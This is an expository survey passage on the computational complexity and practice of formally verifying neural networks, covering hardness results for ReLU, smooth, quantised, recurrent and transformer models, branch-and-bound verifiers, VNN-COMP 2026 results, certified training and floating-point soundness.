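Wang and colleagues deduce that if some continuous classifier is robust within a fixed distance of every point in a finite data set, and never exactly undecided there, then some network gives these points the same labels and can be proved robust at that distance by interval analysis. This is consistent with the three-point theorem, which concerns whether a single network can work for every distance below 1. As the distance approaches 1, the classifier's output approaches zero at the edge of the interval, so the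 error δ has to shrink too.

It also weakens one conclusion that Mirman and colleagues drew from their theorem. When they wrote, the best certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set was about 60 per cent, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95 per cent, and they presented the theorem as an explanation for this gap. But if a robust classifier exists at the distance in question, then there is also one that interval analysis can certify. The obstacle would then be the size of that network or the difficulty of finding it by training.

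### How hard are such networks to construct?

Wang and colleagues ask whether a better construction could be fast. They consider the problem of finding, to within δ, the smallest and largest outputs of a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The problem is trivial if δ is at least 1/2, because 1/2 is a close enough answer for both, but it is NP-hard for every smaller δ. Their proof translates a 3SAT formula into a network whose largest output is above 1/2 + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 − δ if it is not.

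Suppose a polynomial-time method could turn any network into one whose interval bounds are within δ of the original's true range. Combining this method with interval analysis, which also takes polynomial time, would decide 3SAT in polynomial time, so no such method exists unless P = NP. The same argument applies to any other relaxation that can be computed in polynomial time.

### Why an exact rewriting does not make certification easy

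Adding two ReLUs per output seems to contradict the coNP-completeness of certification, since it makes the bounds exact at almost no cost. The network for "X and not X" from the earlier sections has outputs from −1/2 to 1/6, so its clip is

z = −1/2 + ReLU(y + 1/2) − ReLU(y − 1/6)

The joint relaxation immediately proves that z is at most 1/6. This implies the same bound for y only if z and y are equal on the whole region, which requires that y never exceeds 1/6. Checking that the rewriting is correct therefore means solving the original problem.

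If we attach the same clip to the network for "X", the relaxation again proves that z is at most 1/6, but this bound does not hold for y, which reaches 1/2 at x = 1. The bound would hold if an engineer deployed the clipped network instead of the original, but the two networks would behave differently wherever the original exceeds the limit.

Finding the clip is also hard, because its constants are the exact minimum and maximum of the output. Unless NP = coNP, no rewriting can avoid these difficulties for every network. Suppose every safe network had a short equivalent that a polynomial-time relaxation could certify, and a short, easily checked proof that the two networks agree on the region. Then every safe network would have a short proof of safety, which would imply NP = coNP.

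Solving an exact relaxation can also be hard. For a network with one hidden layer, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact without any rewriting. The output is a linear function of the hidden units, and a linear function reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a point of the original set, which here contains only values the network can produce. But the networks that encode 3SAT formulas also have one hidden layer. Computing this relaxation's bounds for them decides whether the formula is satisfiable, and is therefore NP-hard. The triangle relaxation avoids this hardness but, as the previous section showed, gives the same bound whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

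## How hard is certification for transformers, recurrent networks and smooth activations?

Certification is coNP-complete for ReLU networks that apply a fixed number of layers to an input of fixed size. Many other models use smooth activation functions, apply the same layers repeatedly, or, like transformers, read sequences of varying length. With exact arithmetic, repeated layers and unlimited input length can make certification impossible in general, and for smooth activations nobody knows whether an exact algorithm exists. Rounding to a fixed number of bits removes part of the difficulty, and limiting the input's length removes most of the rest.

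### Smooth activations

The proof that reachability is in NP replaces every ReLU with linear conditions and then solves a linear program. This does not work for the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) or for tanh, because their graphs have no straight pieces. A checker also cannot compute the output exactly. For example, tanh(1) is irrational, so a computer can only approximate it, as about 0.76159. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 1/2. Computing enough digits of the largest output will show which side of 1/2 it lies on, unless it equals 1/2, in which case more digits never settle whether the property holds.

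Bollig links this difficulty to Tarski's exponential function problem. The problem asks for an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, the exponential function, inequalities, "for all" and "there exists". Nobody knows whether one exists, although Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Deciding such statements turns out to be equivalent to deciding statements about networks with four activation functions, namely ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and η(x) = ln(1 + max(0, x)). The main step of the proof builds a logarithm out of these functions. For x between 0 and 1,

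ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + η(x)

A statement can use the inverse functions because y = σ⁻¹(x) means the same as σ(y) = x. In the same way, the logarithm gives the exponential function, because y = e^x means the same as ln y = x. Multiplication of positive numbers then follows from x·y = e^(ln x + ln y).

The equivalence concerns statements that may mix "for all" and "there exists". Reachability needs only "there exists", so it could be easier. The theorem therefore does not show that certifying tanh networks is undecidable.

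This difficulty can be avoided with the small tolerance described earlier, which lets the verifier answer either way if the closest output is between δ and 2δ from the forbidden set. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification with this tolerance is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, sigmoid and most other smooth activations, including GELU and Swish, which are common in language models. The certificate is again a violating input. The checker computes the network's output on that input with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 3δ/2 of the forbidden set. An output within δ of the set then appears at most 5δ/4 away and passes, while one more than 2δ away appears more than 7δ/4 away and fails.

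The hardness proof uses smooth units to approximate the ReLU networks of width 4 that are hard to certify. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so a tanh unit can pass on a number nearly unchanged if its input is scaled down and its output is scaled back up. For example, tanh(0.01x)/0.01 is 0.99997 at x = 1. Four units carry the four numbers that the original network stores, and two more approximate one ReLU at a time.

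### Rounded arithmetic

Engineers often quantise a network before deploying it, which means storing its numbers in a few bits, such as 4 to 8. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, explain why proving a property of the exact network does not prove it of the quantised one. Each layer of the quantised network rounds its weighted sums and cuts off values that are too large, and earlier work found a network that satisfies a property at some precisions and violates it at others.

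Certifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the property may refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe that it is larger than either.

The proof translates logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks. For example, consider the formula "for every x there exists a y such that exactly one of them is true". The bit string 01 lists the two possible values of x, and 10 lists the matching choices of y. Comparing the strings bit by bit gives 11, so the formula holds in both cases. With k variables under "for all", the strings need 2ᵏ bits. The translation remains short because it only has to state their length, and 2¹⁰⁰ has just 101 binary digits.

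The hard instances therefore compute with numbers that have an enormous number of bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) separates this case from more realistic ones. The table gives the complexity of finding a violating input. NEXPTIME, in the last row, is like NP except that the certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

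| How the number format enters the problem | Linear inequalities as the property | Properties of individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Stated separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Stated separately, floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

According to the table, the complexity rises only if the property refers to individual bits and the problem also states the number of bits separately from the weights. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić attributed the extra hardness to quantisation, and Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer properties, but by the table's results neither is enough alone.

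If a network uses 8-bit numbers, a violating input has 8 bits per coordinate, so bounding its length no longer requires a proof, as it does in exact arithmetic. The problem is still NP-hard because the reduction from 3SAT needs only weights such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which rounding does not change, and enough bits to count the clauses. About ten bits are enough for 1,000 clauses.

### One block applied many times

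A network that controls a vehicle runs many times in a row, and each output influences the next input. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version, in which a ReLU network N of width 4 repeatedly receives its own output:

xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ)

Each xₖ consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. The question is whether some starting point in a given box reaches a forbidden box within T steps.

They show that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of states, a tape of cells that each contain 0 or 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The network stores the tape to the left of the head in one number, and the state and the rest of the tape in another. Each cell is a base-4 digit, 1 or 3, as in the one-input construction from an earlier section. When the head moves, the network removes the first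 digit from one number and adds a digit to the front of the other. For example, placing the digit 1 in front of 13/16, whose digits are 3 and 1, gives 1/4 + (13/16)/4 = 29/64, whose digits are 1, 3 and 1.

Removing a digit requires multiplying by 4, which also multiplies any error by 4. After 50 removals, an error has grown by a factor of about 10³⁰, so the simulation has to be exact.

As in the one-input construction, the network has to detect invalid digits. Before each step, it tests the next digit of each stored number x. With z = 4x, the test is

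E(z) = ReLU(3 − z − ReLU(5 − 2z − ReLU(2 − z + ReLU(1 − z))))

E is zero if z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive otherwise. For x = 0.6, whose first digit is 2, z is 2.4 and E is 0.4. The network's fourth number is the largest value of E so far, so it never decreases, and the forbidden box contains only points where it is zero. Once the machine reaches an invalid digit, that starting point can no longer count as a violation. Digits that the machine never reads do not matter. The network tests digits only when the machine reaches them, so its size does not depend on the running time.

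The difficulty now depends on how the problem specifies the time limit T:

- If T is in unary, as a row of T marks, the problem is NP-complete. The problem's description is at least as long as the simulation, so a checker can run every step in polynomial time.
- If T is in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. A limit of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 101 digits to write.
- Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every instance correctly. An algorithm for it would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

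The hardness for step limits written in binary does not depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP, because P is known to differ from NEXPTIME. The version without a limit is RE-complete. An algorithm can confirm every violation by running the network until it reaches the forbidden box, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which this never happens. A sound verifier must therefore fail to certify some safe systems, even with unlimited time. This is true even if the starting box contains a single point, so the difficulty comes from the number of steps rather than the number of inputs.

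The problem is undecidable only if the numbers have unlimited precision. If each of the four numbers has 32 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so the sequence must start repeating after at most that many steps. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that a network that never increases the distance between two points would avoid the two harder cases, because their simulation has to keep multiplying by 4.

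### Networks that read a sequence

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, combining each symbol with a list of stored numbers, its hidden state, to produce the next hidden state. After the last symbol, it computes a score. Bollig shows that it is undecidable whether some sequence scores at least 1/2, even for a network with one ReLU layer and a sigmoid output.

The proof starts from probabilistic automata, which move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol they read. It is undecidable whether some sequence of symbols leads such an automaton to an accepting state with at least a given probability. The network's hidden state holds the probability of the automaton being in each state. Each symbol needs its own table of probabilities, but the network uses the same weights at every step, so the proof copies every state once per symbol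 and lets each symbol lead only to its own copies. Every unit has a bias of −1, and the current symbol adds 1 to the units for its own copies. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the bias brings the weighted sum in every other unit to zero or less, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

This argument also needs unlimited precision, because the probabilities can gain digits with every symbol. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D stored numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) hidden states, which makes it a finite automaton. A search for an accepted sequence then only has to store the current hidden state and the number of steps so far, so the problem is in PSPACE.

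### Transformers

A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and turns each one into a vector that depends on the symbol and usually on its position. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through attention, and a small network then processes the result. Attention gives each pair of positions a score and computes a weighted average based on the scores. The table shows the three types of attention that matter here, for a position that gives scores of 2, 2 and 0 to three others.

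| Type | Rule | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | proportional to e^score | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Hardmax | equal shares for the highest scores | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Unique-hard | one position with the highest score | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0 |

Practical models use softmax. Many also have a mask, which lets each position use only earlier ones.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and give one answer. The basic verification question is whether the model accepts any sequence, and they explain how other properties reduce to it. For example, suppose a classifier must accept only texts in which a value follows every key. It violates this property exactly when it accepts some text in which a key lacks its value.

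The next table lists their results and Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin's result for unique-hard attention. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

| Attention | Precision | Length of the text | Does the model accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax | exact, or logarithmic in the length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Softmax or hardmax, no mask, repeating position signals | fixed | unlimited | in NEXPTIME |
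| Hardmax, no mask, any position signals | fixed | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard with a mask | fixed | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hardmax | exact | limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Hardmax | exact | limit in unary | NP-complete |

The undecidability proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to fill a triangle of any size, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on, beginning and ending with given tiles and following rules about which types of tile may be neighbours. No algorithm solves every such puzzle, because the rows can record the successive steps of a Turing machine. The transformer's input text lists the tiles row by row. If a tile in row r is at position i, counting from 0, its right neighbour is at i + 1 and the tile below it is at i + r + 1. For example, the first tile of row 2 is at position 3, and the tile below it is at 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Attention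 looks up these positions, and ReLU units check the rules. Four layers are enough for triangles of every size. The numbers grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so the problem remains undecidable even with logarithmic precision.

A transformer with fixed precision and no mask can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Sälzer and colleagues show that any very long text it accepts contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the answer. So if the transformer accepts at least one text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. That text is the certificate that places the problem in NEXPTIME.

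A mask makes much longer texts necessary. Bergsträßer and colleagues again use tiles, but this time in a rectangle with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. The text gives the column number before every tile. With N = 2, a row might be

00 a # 01 b # 10 a # 11 c #

and the next row starts again at 00. To check that the column numbers go up by one, each position looks at the most recent # before it. To find the neighbouring tile in the previous row, it looks for the most recent position with the same column number. Comparing two column numbers takes only N bit comparisons, so a small transformer can check rows of 2ᴺ tiles. Each row can represent the memory of a machine with 2ᴺ cells, which makes the problem EXPSPACE-hard.

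Such a machine can count up to a number with 2ⁿ binary digits, so the shortest accepted text can have more than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. The construction requires looking up the most recent match. If every layer uses the earliest match instead, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Checking whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

These theorems do not settle how hard it is to verify softmax transformers with fixed precision. According to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), unique-hard attention is at least as expressive as these models, so its hardness does not automatically carry over to them. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that with unlimited precision, verification is undecidable for softmax transformers too, even without position signals. *The Counting Power of Transformers* also cites a 2026 proof that verification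 is undecidable for C-RASP, a small programming language. C-RASP has the same expressive power as a class of softmax transformers whose precision is bounded everywhere except inside the attention computation.

### A fixed context window

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and read their own output as they go. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, concludes that transformers that work this way can simulate every Turing machine if they may write an unlimited number of intermediate tokens. A real model's context window limits how many tokens it can read at once.

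With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about 100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000 possible prompts. With a window of a million tokens, there are about 10^5,000,000. Even for prompts of ten tokens, there are 10^50 possibilities, more than the number of possible combinations of the five 32-bit inputs to an ACAS Xu network.

The number of prompts is finite, so the problem is decidable. A violating prompt is a short certificate that the property fails. Each token takes 17 bits, so a prompt that fills the 100,000-token window takes about 210 kilobytes, and a checker needs to run the model on it only once. If the property concerns a written answer of limited length, the certificate can include the answer, and the checker confirms that the model can produce each token in turn. As long as the property is easy to check, deciding whether a violation exists is in NP and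 certification is in coNP.

This assumes that the window's full length counts toward the input size, as it does when the limit is written in unary. A binary limit would suit models whose window is exponentially larger than their description. Large language models have billions of parameters and far fewer tokens in their window, so their windows are not that large.

Certification is still coNP-hard if the context window may grow from one model to the next, and softmax attention is enough to show this. An assignment to the n variables of a 3SAT formula can be encoded as a prompt of n tokens, each meaning "true" or "false". The first layer turns a "true" at position i into a vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and a "false" into a vector of zeros. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives each position the weight 1/n, so the last position receives the whole assignment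 divided by n. ReLU layers can then multiply by n and check the clauses as before. They do not need the gadget that forces inputs to be 0 or 1, because each token already means either "true" or "false".

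## Why do verifiers succeed on many trained networks, and where do they stop?

The theorems in the earlier sections concern the hardest instances and do not show how often such instances arise in practice. In the 2026 competition for verification tools, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,409 of 3,618 instances within the time limits. These included properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Yet it left more than a third of the instances undecided for two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty, and the number of cases the tool has to check is a better one.

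### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a bound on the output, and where the bound is too weak to prove the property, they split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier methods, including Reluplex, fit this scheme. They illustrate it with a network that has two inputs between −2 and 2:

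a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b

The property is that y stays above −5. It holds, because y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which is never below −4.

α,β-CROWN first looks for a violating input. An attack starts somewhere in the region and moves the input in small steps, each in the direction that lowers y fastest. Here it may end at (2, 2), where y = −4, which does not violate the property. If an attack succeeds, the tool can stop there.

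If the attack fails, the tool computes a bound. Interval arithmetic puts a and b between 0 and 4, so y is at least −8, which is too weak. (The triangle relaxation would already give −4, but intervals make it possible to show a split in a network this small.)

The tool then splits on an unstable neuron, for example a. If a is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so b is 0 and y is at least −4. If a is inactive, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so y is again at least −4. Both cases satisfy the property, which completes the proof. On a larger network, some cases would still have weak bounds, and the tool would split those again. Once it has split on every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case and a linear program gives the exact minimum, so the method is complete in exact arithmetic.

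Each split adds a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Solving a linear program with these conditions for every case would take too long on large networks, so α,β-CROWN adds each condition to the bound with a non-negative multiplier β. In the left half of the "X and not X" example, where x is at most 1/2, one of the linear upper bounds was 2x − 1/2, which reaches 3/2 over the whole interval from 0 to 1. In the left half, β(1/2 − x) is never negative, so adding it gives another valid upper bound. With β = 2, the sum is 1/2 for every x, which is the tightest bound this line can give there. The tool searches for good values of β and the slopes α with gradient steps, and a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once.

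A verifier's speed also depends on what it splits and in what order. Early tools often split the input region instead of the neurons, which works for an ACAS Xu network, with its five inputs, but works poorly for images. Bunel and colleagues introduced a rule that takes little compute and uses the network's structure to choose which neuron to split next. In some tests, their methods were almost a hundred times as fast as earlier ones.

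α,β-CROWN also includes the cutting planes of Zhou and colleagues, which exclude combinations of neuron states that the tool has already settled. Shorter combinations exclude more. If the tool has proved the property for inputs where neurons A and B are both active, it checks whether "B active" would have been enough on its own. If so, it can skip every later case in which B is active, whatever the state of A.

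Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, collect such facts before the main search. Their method fixes each unstable neuron as active and then as inactive, computes quick bounds each time, and records which other neurons this forces into one state. In the small network above, fixing a as active forces b to be inactive, so the search can skip every case where both are active. Adding the method to α,β-CROWN and Marabou let them prove up to 34 per cent more instances.

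### What determines the number of splits

The running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time to bound one case. A larger network makes each bound slower to compute, but each additional level of splitting can double the number of cases. Ten levels give up to 1,024 cases, and 40 levels give up to about 10¹².

The small network needs different numbers of splits for different questions, if the tool uses interval bounds:

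| Both inputs lie between | Property | Lower bound before splitting | Unstable neurons | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | y > −5 | −8 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 and 2 | y > −9 | −8 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | y > −5 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | y > −4.1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the safety margin (the distance between the true minimum and the limit) is large enough for a loose bound to prove the property. In the third row, the region is smaller, which tightens the bound. In the last row, neither neuron is unstable, so the bound is exact and even a margin of 0.1 is enough.

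Bunel and colleagues also found that region size matters. For convolutional image classifiers, the difficulty of verification depended on the size of the allowed perturbation as well as the size of the network. These results don't rule out the worst case. The odd-number network in an earlier section has only one hidden layer, but any proof that splits on its neurons needs exponentially many cases.

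### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. In the 2026 edition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks with 553 networks. Each instance has a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark usually total at most six hours. The tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each incorrect one lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points so the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

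The table shows selected results from the regular track, which contained 24 of the benchmarks and 3,373 of the instances. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved safe | Violations found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
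| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also settled all 245 instances of the extended track. Vibecheck, in second place, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It combines most of the known techniques with its own GPU-based branch and bound.

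SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and never splits. It found 85 per cent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Part of this gap arose because SuperSimple ran on slower hardware, without a GPU, and could not handle some network types. Results on individual benchmarks also show that the need for splits depends little on network size. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 safe instances on a malware-detection benchmark whose networks have 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters, but only 54 of 139 on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 13,000 parameters each.

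The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved safe | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor control) | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
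| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu is no longer a difficult test for the best tools. In 2017, checking some of its properties took days, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

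LSNC-ReLU has by far the smallest network in the table, but most tools failed on it. Its properties concern the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, and each must hold across a large part of the state space rather than in a tiny box around one image. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 safe instances. PyRAT found eight violations but proved no instances safe.

Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided in the regular track, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks. The overall success rate of 94 per cent depends on the instances and time limits that the benchmarks' proposers chose, so it is not an estimate for neural networks in general. SafeNLP supplied almost a third of the instances in the regular track. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a basic CROWN bound could certify.

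### A network of 138 million parameters and one of 76,000

VGGNet16 and the vision transformers both classify photographs, but their verification questions differ greatly. The VGGNet16 properties range from changes to one randomly chosen pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A single pixel can affect at most 576 of the roughly 3.2 million units in the first layer, because each unit takes input from a patch of only 3 × 3 pixels. The other units in that layer stay constant, so a verifier can compute their values exactly.

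For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 input values can change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. These models have only two or three layers, but their attention computes a softmax and multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. A ReLU becomes linear after one split, while the functions in attention remain curved however often the tool splits their range, so each split reduces the approximation error without removing it.

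The selection of instances exaggerates the contrast. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple CROWN-like method could certify and images on which an attack succeeded. It also has a limit of 100 seconds per instance, while the limits for VGGNet16 average 20 minutes. On these instances, VGGNet16 was easier to verify despite being about 2,000 times as large, but the results do not show that every transformer is harder to verify than every large convolutional network.

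One tool, ACT, answered "safe" on all 200 transformer instances, while the next best tool settled 123. ACT's result is hard to check because the organisers can reject a false "safe" answer only if some tool finds a violating input, and no tool found one on this benchmark. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers.

A separate benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this problem by using networks with violating inputs that ordinary attacks rarely find. On this benchmark, NeuralSAT received eight of its penalties and α,β-CROWN received its only one. Vibecheck found 39 violations and proved 14 instances without an error.

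### Deliberately hard instances

Two benchmarks test the tools on instances designed to be hard. SAT ReLU uses almost the same reduction as the NP-hardness proof. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, each converted into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output evaluates the formula, and the second is positive if any input coordinate lies strictly between 0 and 1. To violate the property, an input must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses gives a network with 700 hidden units.

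Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) settled all 100 instances. NNV and n2v found a violating input for every satisfiable formula but could not prove any of the others unsatisfiable. This matches the earlier result that a violation is easier to certify than safety.

These results are consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns how the running time grows with the size of the formula. A hundred variables is small for 3SAT, and programs that work directly on formulas usually solve random instances of this size in well under a second. The benchmark shows that general-purpose verifiers can handle encoded formulas of moderate size, although these networks were not trained.

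Relusplitter starts from ordinary verification instances, including some from ACAS Xu, and makes them harder without changing what the network computes. It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. Suppose, for instance, that a unit's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always active and outputs z. The same value can be written with two unstable units:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

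At z = 2, the triangle relaxation now allows an output of 2.5, although the true output is still 2. A verifier must split to recover the precision it had before. The modified instances had three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 120 instances, NeuralSAT and ACT each settled 108, and PyRAT settled 94.

The extra difficulty comes from the choice of network, not from the function it computes. Training can also produce networks that are easier to verify.

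### Training for verifiability

Ordinary training reduces a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Training for verifiability also uses an upper bound on the loss over the whole region around each example. If interval arithmetic supplies the bound, the same gradient methods that reduce the ordinary loss can reduce it too. This favours networks with tight bounds, which often have fewer unstable neurons and larger safety margins.

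A bound from intervals alone is so loose that it restricts the network severely. MTL-IBP, the method behind one of the 2026 benchmarks, therefore mixes it with the loss on attacked images:

loss = (1 − κ) · (loss on attacked images) + κ · (interval bound on the loss)

A larger κ, between 0 and 1, makes the network easier to certify but usually less accurate.

The table shows results for four of the benchmark's six networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness.

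| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the loss in accuracy is about 12 percentage points for changes of 2/255 and about 38 points for 8/255. Training on attacked images alone also lowers ordinary accuracy, so not all of this loss comes from making the network verifiable.

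Because the verifier leaves some images undecided, these figures do not establish whether the wide or the standard network is more robust to changes of 2/255. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but it also has more than twice as many undecided images. If all of those turned out to be robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, while the standard network's could not exceed 72.6 per cent.

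Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions remained undecided after 1,000 seconds. The competition used 60 of the questions, including 18 of the undecided ones. With an average of six minutes per question, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33.

### Spreading verification over several GPUs

Memory also limits verifiers, which usually keep the network's weights and the coefficients of their linear bounds on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques for training large models to split this data across several GPUs, though its experiments used only two.

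Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound coefficients across GPUs. The largest network tested had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, or about 1.07 billion weights. Dividing it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. This experiment measured only memory and did not prove a property. On deeper networks the bounds became much looser, because the method used plain interval bounds for some of the hidden layers. With six layers, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by more than 700.

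The second technique divides only the weights and reassembles each layer just before the verifier needs it. The bounds are identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39 per cent. With this technique, the verifier proved a property of a CIFAR-100 image classifier from the 2024 competition, using α-CROWN bounds without any splits. One GPU could prove the same property with about the same memory, 4.6 gigabytes.

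The division saved no memory there because the weights took up only 95 megabytes, while the slopes α, which the verifier optimises separately for individual neurons, took up more than four gigabytes. Branch and bound increases memory use further because every case in a batch needs its own slopes. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes filled about 1.5 gigabytes when the tool processed 4,096 cases at a time. The paper proposes spreading the slopes over several GPUs as the next step. This would make room for larger networks and batches, but it would not reduce the number of cases.

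### Real numbers and rounded programs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but deployed networks round their results, so the value of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A layer may add thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles together. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

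Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, so their bounds always contain the exact real-number output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that the deployed program's output can still fall outside these bounds. They also tested eight verifiers, including two methods from α,β-CROWN, on networks they designed for the test. Every verifier certified a network that violated the property when run at a different numerical precision.

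Szász and colleagues built their networks to exploit rounding, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces a network with this problem. The problem matters most when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive the verifier. A proof can cover the deployed program if the program always performs the same operations in the same order and the interval analysis matches its order, precision and rounding exactly. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest sum is NP-hard, which would add a second source of hardness to verification.

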